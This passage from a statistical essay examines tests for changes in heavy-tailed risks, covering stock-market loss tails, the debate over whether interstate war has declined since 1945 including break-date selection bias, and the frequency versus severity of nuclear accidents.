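| Jump from 0.3 to 0.5 at mid-record | 3.3 to 2.0 | 56% | 63% |
| Jump from 0.3 to 0.4 at mid-record | 3.3 to 2.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Steady rise from 0.2 to 0.5 | 5.0 to 2.0 | 31% | 32% |
| Steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 | 5.0 to 3.3 | 12% | 11% |

If the date were known, an F test with the same number of exceedances would detect the larger jump about 72% and 88% of the time. Gradual change is even harder to detect. The test missed even a steady fall in the exponent from 5 to 2 in more than two-thirds of the simulations.

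These results are for exact power laws and independent observations. When the data came from a Student-t distribution, whose tail only approaches a power law, the detection rate for the larger jump fell to 29% and 38%. In simulations with strong volatility clustering and no change in the exponent, the test gave false positives 13–14% of the time.

### When a change of scale looks like a change of shape

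Changing the scale of all events doesn't change a power law's exponent, but it can still change the estimated exponent. Li and Peng show this with a control experiment. They generated 9,000 independent observations with a constant gamma of 0.25 (a = 4) and multiplied them by a scale that changed over time. In one version, the scale drifted smoothly up and down. In the other, it doubled during the middle tenth of the record.

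Li and Peng compared their estimator with an alternative that sets a new threshold at every date and divides by the expected number of exceedances. Around the doubling of the scale, the alternative's estimate of gamma dropped to 0.15, as though the tail exponent had risen from 4 to 6.7. With the smooth drift, it moved by 0.07 in either direction. These errors arise because the threshold lags behind changes in the scale. After a jump, many moderate events count as exceedances until the threshold catches up, which makes the tail look lighter. Li and Peng's own estimator was never off by more than 0.03, because all observations in a window share one threshold.

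A test can have the same weakness. When they measured deviations from an estimate based on one threshold for the whole record, the false positive rate under randomly changing volatility rose from 12% to 35%. They also point out that cumulative-sum tests with a single threshold, including the kind Quintos and colleagues introduced, reject whenever the scale or the exponent of exceedances changes. A rejection is therefore evidence that risk changed, but further work has to establish which of the two changed.

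### Thirty-six years of stock losses

Li and Peng applied their test to daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from January 1990 to June 2026. This record covers 9,179 trading days, far more than the number of wars in any list. A simple rolling Hill estimate of the tail exponent varies between 1.3 and 4.2, which suggests dramatic changes. Their smoother estimate varies only between 2.4 and 4.6, and the test does not reject a constant exponent (p = 0.22).

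Large losses come in clusters because the market goes through calm and volatile periods. To remove this effect, Li and Peng fitted a GARCH model, which predicts each day's volatility from recent returns, and divided each day's return by its predicted volatility. The test on the filtered series rejects a constant exponent, with p = 0.019. The p-value is 0.008 under a variant of the model in which falls raise volatility more than gains do. The estimated exponent of the GARCH-filtered series ranges from about 7.4 to 3.2.

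The filtered result, which used a target of 200 exceedances, is suggestive. The p-value is 0.035 with a target of 250, 0.106 with 150, and 0.417 with 100. Fewer exceedances mean less power, so the last two p-values do not contradict the first, but the evidence depends on a few choices of threshold. The filtered series includes the absolute sizes of both gains and losses, so it differs from the raw series in more than volatility. Li and Peng checked the false positive rate of the combined procedure on only 40 simulated series, too few to rule out a rate somewhat above 5%.

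The tail also did not become heavier in crises. In the raw data, the average gamma was 0.304 in crisis periods and 0.312 in calm ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.82). However, the crises were short, so the comparison had little power.

Changes in scale mattered more than changes in the exponent for predicting losses. Li and Peng estimated the loss that the market should exceed on 1% of days and checked it against 6,656 days from 2000 on. Losses exceeded the estimate on 1.85% of days when it was fixed using data from the 1990s. Updating the threshold alone reduced this to 1.17%, while updating the exponent as well gave 1.31%. Updating the exponent helped only when they used just the most recent 2,500 days of data, where it reduced the rate from 1.67% to 1.13%.

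## How long must the peace since 1945 last to show a decline in war?

Wars between states start only about once every two years, and most are small, so evidence of a decline builds up slowly. Clauset estimates that the pattern since the Second World War would have to last until at least 2103 before it could be distinguished from chance. Other researchers have estimated 150 or 300 years from 1945. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers count different wars.

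### Replaying two centuries of war

Clauset published the simulation behind this estimate in *Science Advances* in 2018. It uses a stationary model, in which the rules that produce wars never change, and measures how often that model produces a peace like the recent one.

The simulation keeps the real starting year of each of the 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. It then draws a size for each war at random from the 95 recorded sizes. The same size can come up more than once or not at all, so about 37% of the simulated histories contain no war as deadly as the Second World War.

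Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter of the historical record, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Ten of those began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

In 62% of the simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years or more has five or fewer large wars. About 11% contain a burst like the one that included both World Wars, with at least ten large wars in 27 years. Neither pattern is rare enough to rule out a stationary model.

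Because the simulations keep the real starting years, every simulated history has exactly as many wars after 1940 as the real one. This part of the exercise can therefore reveal an unusual run of small wars but not a drop in the number of wars.

### Why 62% and 15% are both right

Suppose someone had picked the years 1940 to 2003 in advance, perhaps because they expected nuclear weapons or the United Nations to affect how often large wars start. The record has 24 large wars in 181 years, so 64 years should contain about 8.5. If large wars start at random at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15%.

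The 62% is the chance that a two-century record contains a stretch this quiet anywhere in it. This is the relevant figure for anyone who noticed the quiet before looking for an explanation. The 15% is the chance that such a stretch falls in these particular years. Neither figure is the probability that the risk of war has stayed the same.

The 15% figure slightly overstates the chance of so few large wars under the stationary model, because the rate of 24 wars in 181 years includes the quiet period. Comparing the two periods directly, with 19 large wars in 117 years against 5 in 64, gives a chance of about 10%.

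### Extending the peace into the future

Clauset continued the simulated histories past 2003 to see when the peace would become statistically significant. In these histories, new wars start at random at the historical rate of one every 1.91 years, with sizes drawn as before. He compared them with a straight line that adds one large war every 12.8 years, which assumes the post-war pace continues indefinitely. The peace becomes significant when 95% of the simulated histories have more large wars than the line.

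The peace must last about 100 years. Clauset also tried two other stationary models, in which the number of large wars varies more, and the estimates across all the models range from 100 to 140 years. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII*, Clauset compares the problem to asking how many times in a row a coin must land on tails before the run looks strange.

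A rough calculation gives the same answer. A century would average about 13 large wars at the historical rate and just under 8 at the post-war rate. If the historical rate had stayed constant, seven or fewer would occur by chance in a little under 5% of centuries, which is just below the usual threshold for rejecting a constant rate.

Clauset says that if there were no large wars after 2003, the peace would become statistically significant only a few decades sooner. This result is harder to reproduce. If the count starts in 2003, about 23 years without a large war would be enough. If it starts in 1823, as it appears to in the simulation, the wait would be about 60 years, because the simulated totals already differ a good deal by 2003. But the post-war pace would then take about 190 years to become significant, not 100. The two published results seem to need different starting points, unless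 the simulation has a feature that this approximation leaves out. The figure of 100 years is best taken as an order of magnitude.

The calculation is also optimistic because the straight line shows the average outcome at the post-war pace, and the actual number of wars would be above that average about half the time. Even if the lower rate were genuine, a test in 2103 would have only about an even chance of detecting it. By the same rough calculation, reaching an 80% chance would take about 200 years.

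### Waiting for another world war

Many people who talk about the long peace mean the absence of wars like the World Wars, not a shortage of wars with 26,625 deaths. For events as rare as the World Wars, Taleb suggests waiting three times the average gap between them before drawing any conclusion. If wars arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none for that long is e^(−3), or about 5%. Taleb puts the required wait at 300 years for wars like the two World Wars.

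The political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated half that. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he said that the world would have to go another 70 to 75 years without such a war, or about 150 in total. He put the historical average at one or two per century. Taleb's rule gives 150 years for a rate of two per century and 300 for a rate of one, so the two estimates differ only because of the rate assumed.

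Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, use the record of the past two thousand years to estimate an average of 136 years between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties. When they scale past casualties to today's population, more conflicts reach that threshold and the average falls to 52 years. The table applies the same rule to each of these estimates.

| Source | Event | Average gap | Years without one needed for significance |
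|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | At least 26,625 battle deaths | 7.5 years | 23 |
| Popular Science | A war like the World Wars, at two per century | 50 years | 150 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | At least 10 million casualties, scaled to today's population | 52 years | 156 |
| Taleb | A war like the World Wars | 100 years | 300 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | At least 10 million casualties, unscaled | 136 years | 407 |
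| Clauset | A war at least as deadly as the Second World War | 161 years | 482 |

The economist Michael Spagat, who thinks that war has declined, accepts this part of the argument. In a talk at York, he said that if huge wars happen once every 80 years on average, a run of 150 years without one could easily be luck. The chance of such a run at that rate is about 15%.

Cirillo and Taleb quote the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was plainly in decline and that nearly forty years of peace had preceded the latest hostilities. If great wars come at random, once a century on average, any given forty years has a 67% chance of containing none, so the peace Buckle cited was weak evidence of a decline. Pinker's evidence has the same weakness, though Buckle's mistake doesn't show that Pinker is making the same one.

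The mean gap of 136 years between conflicts may overstate the wait today. If conflicts arrived at a constant rate, the gaps would differ from their mean by about 100 years on average, or 74% of the mean. The recorded figure is 139 years, and the gaps at every other size in Cirillo and Taleb's table are also too uneven for a constant rate. Missing conflicts are a likely reason, since an unrecorded ancient war turns two ordinary gaps into one long one. The mean also covers two thousand years, although Cirillo and Taleb claim a constant rate only for about the last 500.

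They also point out that a rise in violence would be quicker to establish than a fall. Each war during a rise adds evidence, whereas the evidence for a fall is mostly the absence of wars.

### Does a long wait mean that nothing has changed?

Tests for a change in the rate of large wars have little power. If the true rate had halved in 1940, a test on the wars up to 2003 would have detected the change only about 40% of the time. The counts of 19 large wars in the earlier period and 5 in the later one are compatible with a later rate between one-seventh of the earlier rate and one-third above it. A fall to one-seventh would be dramatic, so these counts don't support Clauset's view that any change must have been modest.

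Clauset is usually careful about this. He writes that efforts to prevent large wars have not yet changed the statistics enough to tell whether they are working, which follows from the simulation. But in the university's account he goes further than the simulation supports, saying that "at least statistically speaking" those efforts have not changed the frequency of war.

Much of the disagreement is about which side has to prove its case. Clauset considers a stationary model the appropriate starting assumption because Richardson's simple rules still fit after two centuries of upheaval. Cirillo and Taleb argue that nobody should build theories on a difference that could be random. That argument counts equally against announcing a decline and announcing that the risk is unchanged, but someone who has to plan for the next war can't wait until 2103 to choose between these two views.

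The stationary model also can't hold indefinitely into the past or the future. Under the model, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance that it comes within 400 years and a 95% chance that it comes within 11,000. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset argued that because no such war has ever happened, the rules must have changed at some point before the nineteenth century. However, the world's population only reached a billion in about 1800, so a war of that size was impossible for nearly all of the period he has in mind.

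### Could better evidence shorten the wait?

Counting large wars discards most of the information about their size. It treats a war with 30,000 battle deaths the same as one with 16 million, and leaves out a war with 26,000. A test of the tail exponent uses the size of every war above the threshold of 7,061 deaths.

With 40 earlier wars above that threshold, the sample-size formula gives about 28 later wars for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled exponent. At one such war every 3.5 years, that would take about a century. If the exponent doubled in 1950, a test would reach that 80% chance by about 2050.

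This is close to the change that Clauset's extrapolation is meant to detect. With a tail exponent of 0.53, about 49% of wars above the threshold reach 26,625 deaths. Doubling the exponent cuts that to 24%, which would roughly halve the number of large wars, as happened after 1940. The exponent test could therefore detect much the same decline about fifty years earlier and with better odds. Part of the gain comes from using the sizes of wars, and the rest from counting the years since 1950 as evidence, whereas the extrapolation sets the quiet decades before 2003 against the violent ones before them. However, the formula for the exponent test assumes that the tail follows a power law, which Clauset's resampling does not. Some researchers who have applied tests of this kind already report a change in 1950 or 1965.

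Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information on where wars happen, who fights them and why might also shorten the wait. He suggests that European powers became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that the two trends may have cancelled out in the global total. Testing each region separately could reveal both trends. But each region has only a fraction of the 95 wars, so splitting the data helps only if the changes within regions are much larger than the change in the total.

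Researchers can also study how wars grow. Clauset and colleagues examined fighting within civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that most large wars become large by escalating, while starting at a high intensity or lasting a long time matters less. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large. A single war can provide many observations of escalation, so researchers might detect a change in how wars escalate sooner than a change in their final size. But these data all come from after the Second World War, so they can't show whether escalation worked differently before it.

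### Wars since 2003

Clauset's data end in 2003. Since then, Russia's war in Ukraine appears to be the only war between states that counts as large. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2025 that more than 45,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died since the full-scale invasion of 2022, which exceeds the threshold of 26,625 deaths even without counting Russian losses.

The war fits the post-war pattern. The post-war pace implies 1.7 large wars over the 22 years from 2004 to 2025, and the historical rate implies 2.9. Only one occurred, so the average gap between large wars since 1940 has grown slightly, from 12.8 years to 14.3. The war rules out Clauset's scenario of no large wars after 2003, but the record so far is consistent with his main extrapolation.

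The extra years strengthen the case for a decline in large wars. The chance of so few since 1940 falls from 15% to about 10% under the simple Poisson calculation, and from 10% to about 5% when the two periods are compared directly. These figures assume that someone chose 1940 in advance, and a single war can change them. The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 was very large, and Eritrea's army fought in it, but it was mainly a civil war. Counting it as a war between states would raise the second figure from about 5% to 8%.

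Smaller wars between states have also been scarce. If they had kept starting at a rate of one every 1.91 years, about 11 or 12 would have begun between 2004 and 2025. By a rough count, no more than about five reached 1,000 battle deaths, and a constant rate would produce so few only about 3% of the time. However, the interstate list leaves out civil wars, which foreign armies now often join, so some of the fighting may have shifted into that category.

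The war in Ukraine, by contrast, weakens the evidence from severity. Hjort's 14 wars from 1965 on had an average log-excess of 1.08, and Ukraine's will be around 3 or 4. Nobody has a reliable death toll yet, but any total between 100,000 and 500,000 lowers the estimated exponent for the later period from 0.93 to between 0.85 and 0.78. The p-value for a difference from the earlier wars rises from 0.035 to between 0.06 and 0.10, even without a correction for how Hjort chose the date. The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh killed roughly 7,000 Armenian and Azerbaijani soldiers, almost exactly the threshold. Including it would bring the p-value back down to about 0.05 if Ukraine's toll is around 400,000.

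## What if the break date is chosen after seeing the data?

The 1965 break date came from a search of the war record, though Hjort had half expected a change in 1945. The statistician Céline Cunen, who offered to run the search, recalls in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that 1965 quickly stood out as the clearest change point. The split at 1965 has a p-value of about 0.035 if the date is treated as fixed in advance, and about 0.25 after allowing for the search.

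Searching the data for a break date makes an ordinary p-value too small, because some date will show a sizeable difference between the exponents estimated before and after it, even if the true exponent never changed. By a rough calculation, about half of searches through 51 wars with a constant exponent would pick a date where the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 or more.

### The 1965 result recalculated

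Hjort's University of Oslo post reports a p-value of 0.007 for the same split, instead of 0.035. Entering the F test's degrees of freedom, 74 and 28, in reverse order gives 0.007, so his figure may be a mistake.

The likelihood-ratio statistic for the split is 4.7. This exceeds the critical value of 3.84 for a date fixed in advance, but not the 8.68 needed when the date is chosen by searching the data. With 37 wars before the split and 14 after, the later exponent would have to be about 2.7 times the earlier one to reach 8.68, but Hjort's estimate is 2.06 times.

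The result also depends heavily on one war. In the Correlates of War data, the main phase of the Vietnam War begins on 7 February 1965 and has about a million battle deaths. Vietnam falls at the estimated change point, and the search method includes that war in the earlier group, making it the last of the 37 wars before the change. The table shows what happens if the split comes slightly earlier.

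| Where the record is split | Wars before and after | a before | a after | p-value for a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the Korean War | 35 and 16 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Between the Korean and Vietnam wars | 36 and 15 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Just after the Vietnam War began | 37 and 14 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.035 |

No other war above the threshold began between Korea and Vietnam, so the whole difference between the first and last rows comes from moving two wars across the break date. A search for a decline will often select a date just after a very large war, because that puts the war in the earlier, more violent period.

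Hjort ran two further checks on the same 51 wars. The first was a cumulative-sum test of whether the exponent was constant. Its path peaked at the Vietnam War, but he concedes that the peak was too low to reject a constant exponent. Calculated from the published averages, the peak is about 0.85, below the critical value of 1.35, and the p-value is about 0.46. The second check weighted the sums to make them more sensitive to a single change point and gave a p-value of 0.06. If Hjort tuned the weights after seeing the first path peak at Vietnam, 0.06 is also too low.

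These checks don't show that the exponent stayed the same. If it had doubled in 1965, a test that allowed for the search for a break date would have detected the change only about one time in four. Hjort reports a low p-value but warns that any real change was probably less abrupt than the model assumes, and that the range of plausible dates is very wide.

### Why significant estimates tend to be too large

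Even if Hjort had named 1965 in advance and the exponent really had risen from 0.45 to 0.93, the test would have had a power of only about 63%. Because the samples are small, the statistically significant estimates of the ratio between the two exponents would also be too high, averaging about 2.5 when the true ratio was 2.06.

The exaggeration is worse for smaller changes. If the true ratio were 1.5, the test would detect the change about a quarter of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 2.2. Hjort's estimate of 2.06 is therefore what one might expect if the true ratio were only 1.5.

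If the exponent rose from 0.45 to 0.93, the chance that a war above the threshold becomes as deadly as the Second World War fell by a factor of about 40, compared with about 6 if the exponent rose by a factor of 1.5, to about 0.68. Searching for the break date exaggerates the change further, because the search picks the date that gives the greatest contrast.

### Other choices have the same effect

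After seeing the results, a researcher can also choose the list of wars, the threshold, and whether to count total deaths or deaths relative to world population. Each choice may be reasonable, but trying several and keeping the most striking result produces false positives in the same way as searching for a break date.

Spagat and van Weezel (2018) state openly in *On the Decline of War* that they changed four things from Clauset's analysis. They divided deaths by world population, used a different list of wars, included civil wars, and tried 1950 as well as 1945 for the break. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 56%. The analyses share many of the same wars, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

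For every war size in the record, their test calculates the share of earlier wars that reached it. The p-value is the probability that so few later wars would reach that size if the share had stayed the same. No p-value comes close to 0.05 with a break in 1945, but with a break in 1950, many fall below 0.05 and some below 0.01.

Two wars again account for most of the difference. The Korean War and the main phase of the Chinese Civil War both began between 1945 and 1950, and both are among the eight largest wars in the data relative to world population. Moving the break to 1950 puts all eight in the earlier period. The result also depends on the minimum size of war included in the test. As that minimum is lowered from the very largest wars, the p-value falls well below 0.05, but it climbs back to around 0.5 once the test includes Vietnam, Iran–Iraq and South Sudan. At still smaller sizes it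 drops below 0.05 again.

The test also treats the share of large wars in the earlier period as known exactly, although it is estimated from only a handful of wars. With a break in 1945, the three largest of 574 wars all came in the earlier period, and the test gives a p-value of 0.17. But the earlier period has 362 of the wars, so the probability that all three would fall there by chance is 0.25, which is the corrected p-value. By a rough calculation, the same correction raises the p-value for the eight largest wars and a 1950 break from just under 0.02 to about 0.04.

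Spagat and van Weezel say that their result depends on adjusting for population, so they don't show the unadjusted results. They defend the adjustment as the right way to measure a random person's risk of dying in war, which is a good reason to use it whatever the result. Still, the unadjusted p-values would have shown readers how much the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

The threshold can matter as much as the date. Spagat and van Weezel also fitted separate power laws to interstate wars before and after 1945 and found almost identical tail exponents of 0.54 and 0.55. With Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths in both periods, a split just before the Korean War gives 0.48 and 0.64. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the separate fits used different thresholds.

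Researchers also choose what to compare. Slides for a University of Oslo talk use a method by Cunen and Hjort to test for changes in the median and upper quartile of the sizes of the 95 interstate wars. The change in the median is not significant, but the change in the upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed, has a p-value of 0.022. Doubling this to allow for the two comparisons gives 0.044. Allowing for a third comparison would raise it above 0.05.

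Cunen (2018), in *Wars and Whales*, measured the effect of this kind of selection in a study of whether Antarctic minke whales were losing fat. She simulated 1,000 datasets with a known yearly change. For each one, she used a standard procedure to pick the best of seven models and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the same data. Only 61% of the intervals contained the true change, because they did not account for the uncertainty about which model to use.

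### Different choices, different dates

The published analyses of war disagree about when the change came, and they also measure different things.

| Analysis | Wars included | What is compared | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oslo | 51 largest interstate wars | Tail exponent | 1965 |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 interstate wars | Full distribution of battle deaths | 1950, with 1939 and 1965 also plausible |
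| Cunen and Hjort | 95 interstate wars | Full distribution, combined with the use of "anti-war" in books | 1965 |
| Fagan and colleagues | Interstate, civil and other wars | Any change in the distribution | About 1910 and 1950, possibly the 1830s and 1994 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Interstate, civil and other wars | Share of wars above each size, adjusted for population | 1950 rather than 1945 |

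Several of these analyses point to 1950, which is some evidence for a change around then, but their datasets overlap heavily, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate data. All the datasets include the Korean War, and an analysis that puts the war just before the break will tend to find a decline.

Nygård and colleagues make a stronger case for a change than the 1965 split of the tail does. They use all 95 wars instead of 51, and Cunen reports that the fall in the upper quartile after 1950 was significant even after allowing for uncertainty about the date. But the upper quartile can fall without a change in the tail exponent, because it lies far below the size of a world war. A quarter of the 95 wars had at least about 26,600 deaths.

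Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, let an algorithm choose both the number of changes and their dates, so that their view of history would not influence the answer. The dates still depend on which data the algorithm is given. In the Correlates of War data, it finds changes in 1913 and 1946. After adjusting for population, it finds five candidate dates, 1883, 1912, 1952, 1956 and 1994. Fagan and colleagues think that one of the two dates in the 1950s probably reflects a sharp change in world population rather than in battle deaths.

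Fagan and colleagues also tested their two penalties for false positives, using simulated records of 600 events with no change. With the mBIC penalty, the algorithm found at least one change in about 45% of the records, and with CROPS it found three or more in about 64%. Accepting only the dates found with both penalties should lower these high rates. The algorithm does not always find a change, however. It found none in the wars between non-state groups.

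Fagan and colleagues' results also complicate the idea of a decline. If wars changed around 1910 and again around 1950, the period between may have been exceptionally violent, and the years since may resemble the nineteenth century. They say their results support the long peace by way of this "great violence". A model with a single change point can't distinguish a return to earlier conditions from a new and lasting peace.

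### Can history supply the date?

A researcher who has a reason, independent of the death tolls, to expect a change in a particular year doesn't have to search for a break date, so the higher critical value isn't needed. The founding of the United Nations and the first use of nuclear weapons both make 1945 a natural choice. Statesmen founded the United Nations to prevent another world war, before there were any post-war data.

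Spagat and van Weezel criticise Cirillo and Taleb for treating a list of war sizes and dates as the only admissible evidence. They argue that peace treaties, international institutions and progress on human rights are also evidence about whether war has declined. This is a fair point, because a change in the exponent is more plausible if something happened that could have caused it.

However, historical explanations are easy to find after the fact. Hjort's post playfully connects 1965 with the flower power that soon followed. Fagan and colleagues link their possible change in the 1830s to the decline of the great-power congress system, and the one in the 1990s to the end of the Cold War. They call these explanations speculative and warn that looking for change points to support a hypothesis can create bias. An explanation adds little to the evidence for the date the search found if someone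 would have offered one for almost any date.

Even 1945 is not entirely independent of the data. Gaddis wrote about the long peace in 1986, after four decades without another world war, and much of the interest in 1945 comes from the peace that followed. Still, 1945 is much easier to defend as a date chosen in advance than 1950 or 1965.

The evidence for a change in 1945 is also weaker. When Hjort split all 95 wars at that year, the median fell from 11,808 deaths to 5,330, but he describes the difference between the distributions as short of drastically significant. The Akaike information criterion favoured separate distributions for the two periods, but with two extra parameters that requires only a p-value below about 0.14.

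Cunen and Hjort looked for independent evidence of the date in the text of millions of books. They reasoned that if attitudes to war changed, the use of the word "anti-war" should have changed at about the same time. The word data alone gave a date of 1962, and the battle deaths alone gave 1950. Combining them gave 1965, even when the word data had only a fifth of the weight.

This analysis also required several choices. The use of "anti-war" changed most clearly around 1914, when the word first became common. Cunen and Hjort decided this was not the change they were interested in and left out the earlier years. They also assumed that the word data and the battle deaths changed at the same date. They present the analysis as an illustration of their method and acknowledge that it rests on strong assumptions, so it adds little to the case for 1965.

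### Making the evidence more reliable

The simplest safeguard is to fix the break date, the list of wars, the threshold and the test before looking at the death tolls. It is too late to do this for wars before 2003, because everyone who studies them already knows roughly when the largest ones happened. The next best option is a test whose critical value accounts for the search over dates. Cunen recommends testing whether the record is constant before looking for a change point, because her method assumes there is one and gives a date even if nothing changed. She writes that she and her co-authors should perhaps have run such a test before searching the war data, and describes their results as a way of generating hypotheses.

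The best date should also come with a confidence set, which contains every date consistent with the data. To construct one, Cunen measures how much worse each date fits than the best one, and uses simulations to decide how large a gap excludes a date. By a common large-sample approximation, a 95% set excludes a date only if its likelihood-ratio statistic is at least 7.4 below the maximum. For the tail of the war data, the maximum is 4.7 and the statistic can't go below zero, so the 95% set contains every date in the record.

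Researchers can also report every analysis they tried, so that readers can see whether a decline appears under most reasonable choices or only a few. Counting the significant results is not enough, because analyses of the same wars tend to give similar results. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the order of the wars many times, running the full set of analyses on each shuffled record, and counting how often the strongest result is at least as strong as the strongest one from the real record.

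With a large dataset, researchers can use one half to choose the date and the other half to test it, as Cunen and her colleagues did with data on more than 4,000 whales. With only 51 wars, splitting the data would reduce the power to detect a change like the one Hjort estimates from about 63% to about 37%, even if the first half led to the right date.

The claim of a change in 1965 can still be tested on wars that happened after the data were collected. If the change was real, their sizes should follow an exponent of about 0.93 instead of 0.45. Comparing them with the 37 earlier wars would require about 25 new wars above the threshold for 80% power, which would take roughly 90 years at the historical rate. Testing only for a rise in the exponent would cut this to about 60 years. So far, the wars in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh point in opposite directions.

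## Has the frequency changed, or the severity?

A change in the frequency of disasters alters the time between them, while a change in the tail exponent alters their sizes. The distinction matters for nuclear power, where costly accidents have become much rarer per reactor since the 1970s, but two of the later ones, Chernobyl and Fukushima, together cost about five times as much as all other recorded accidents combined.

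### Gaps and sizes

Suppose n exceedances occur in T years and their log-excesses add up to S. If the events arrive at random at a rate of λ per year, the log-likelihood of the record is

n ln(λ) − λT + n ln(a) − aS

The first two terms contain only λ and the last two only a, so researchers can estimate each separately. The best estimate of the frequency is n/T. It has the same form as the Hill estimate, n/S, because log-excesses and the gaps between random events are both exponentially distributed.

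Their precision is the same too. A random count has a variance equal to its mean, so the logarithm of an estimated rate has a variance of about 1/n. Comparing two periods gives

variance of ln(estimated rate ratio) ≈ 1/n1 + 1/n2

This is also the variance for the exponent ratio, so each exceedance gives as much information about frequency as about the exponent. With two periods of equal length, detecting a halved frequency with 80% power takes about 49 events before the change and 25 after it. Detecting a doubled exponent takes 33 events in each period.

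Because a changed exponent matters most for the largest events, a fall in frequency combined with a heavier tail can make small events rarer and very large ones more common. The two effects cancel at

M = (λ1/λ2)^(1/(a1 − a2))

times the threshold. For example, if the frequency halves while the exponent falls from 0.80 to 0.55, events more than 16 times the threshold become more common. Those more than 1,000 times the threshold become almost three times as common, even though the total number of events has halved.

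### Why a change in frequency usually shows first

When no exceedances occur, n and S are both zero and the log-likelihood is just −λT. This depends on λ but not on a, so a long period without exceedances is evidence of a low frequency but gives no information about severity. For example, at the historical rate of 0.28 large interstate wars a year, eleven years without one would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

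Researchers can also count events that are too small to follow the power law and so can't be used to estimate its exponent. A count requires only a consistent definition of which events to include.

Nuclear accidents show how much it helps to count smaller events. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, and found little or no sign, depending on the database, that the industry had learned from past accidents. Their rate implies about four core melts in the roughly 15,000 reactor-years of experience at the time. With two in each half of the record, the rate would have to fall about sixteenfold for a test to detect the change reliably. About 100 accidents cost at least $20 million, and these show a decline in frequency. But the decline applies to core melts only if the mix of small and large accidents stayed the same.

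Clustering is a bigger problem for frequency than for the exponent. If one crisis sets off several events, counting them separately overstates the evidence about the underlying rate, even when their sizes are unrelated. *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes* (Bücher and Jennessen, 2022) shows that the usual critical values for detecting a change in frequency do not apply to such data, and uses resampling to obtain new ones.

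### When the frequency of extremes varies but the exponent does not

Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou (2016), in *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, developed a theory for records in which extremes become more or less frequent while the tail exponent stays fixed. "Heteroscedastic" here refers to the changing frequency of extremes, rather than its usual meaning of changing spread in the data.

The theory compares the tail at each date with a single reference tail. For very large x,

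P(observation i exceeds x) / P(reference exceeds x) → c(i/n)

The function c, called the scedasis function, averages 1 over the record. Where c equals 2, extremes are twice as frequent as average. The ratio can approach a positive number only if the exponents are equal. If they differed, one tail would shrink faster than the other, and the ratio would fall to zero or grow without limit as x increased.

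The method uses one threshold for the whole record. It estimates c from the dates of the exceedances and the exponent from their sizes, using the Hill estimator. Einmahl and colleagues prove that the two estimates are independent in large samples, so an error in one does not make the other more likely to be too high or too low.

Zhou (2016), in slides also titled *Statistics of heteroscedastic extremes*, describes two tests for a change in frequency and two for a change in the exponent. The simpler test of frequency compares, at each point in the record, the share of exceedances that have occurred with the share of the record that has passed. With 100 exceedances, it rejects a constant frequency at the 5% level if the two shares ever differ by more than about 14 percentage points. One test of the exponent divides the record into blocks with equal numbers of exceedances and checks whether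 their Hill estimates differ by more than chance would explain. A varying frequency does not affect this comparison, because the blocks have equal numbers of exceedances rather than equal numbers of years.

For daily returns on the S&P 500 from 1988 to 2007, the tests strongly rejected a constant frequency of extremes but not a constant exponent (p-values of 0.98 and 0.76). When Zhou extended the data to 2012, the tests also rejected a constant exponent, so the theory no longer applied.

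Zhou describes a varying c as evidence that extremes were "more severe" in some periods, which seems to contradict the word "frequency". Both descriptions can hold because the data consist of one return per day, so when losses grow, more days cross the threshold. A change of scale therefore appears as a change in frequency, although it can also distort a badly designed estimate of the exponent, as Li and Peng's control experiment showed.

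De Haan and Zhou (2020), in *Trends in Extreme Value Indices*, allow the exponent a to change over time. They divide the record into short windows, calculate a Hill estimate of gamma (1/a) in each, and add up the estimates in time order. If gamma is constant, the running total should follow a straight line, so their test measures the largest departure from that line.

The test needs many exceedances. In simulations where the exponent fell steadily from 1 to 0.5, it detected the change in 26% to 41% of records with 100 exceedances, depending on the width of the windows. With 200 exceedances, it succeeded in 56% to 73%.

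On the same S&P 500 data from 1988 to 2012, this test did not reject a constant exponent, contrary to the earlier result. De Haan and Zhou suggest that their test has less power because it allows frequency to vary more freely. Extending the data back to 1963 produced a rejection, but dependence between neighbouring days could have caused it. When they split the data into alternate days, one half showed no significant change and the other showed one only at some thresholds. Splitting the data also reduces power, so it remains unclear after fifty years of daily data whether the exponent changed, although twenty years had been enough to establish that the frequency varied.

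### Nuclear accidents per reactor

In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) compiled 216 accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2014, including some at fuel plants and waste sites. They measured severity by cost in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for each death, and analysed the 104 events that cost at least $20 million. They counted events with a common cause as one, so the three meltdowns at Fukushima do not inflate the frequency.

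The number of reactors grew sharply until about 1990, so frequency is measured as the number of events per operating reactor per year. This rate fell substantially from its level in the 1960s and 1970s, fell again after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at about 0.003. With 388 reactors running, that is a little over one costly event a year.

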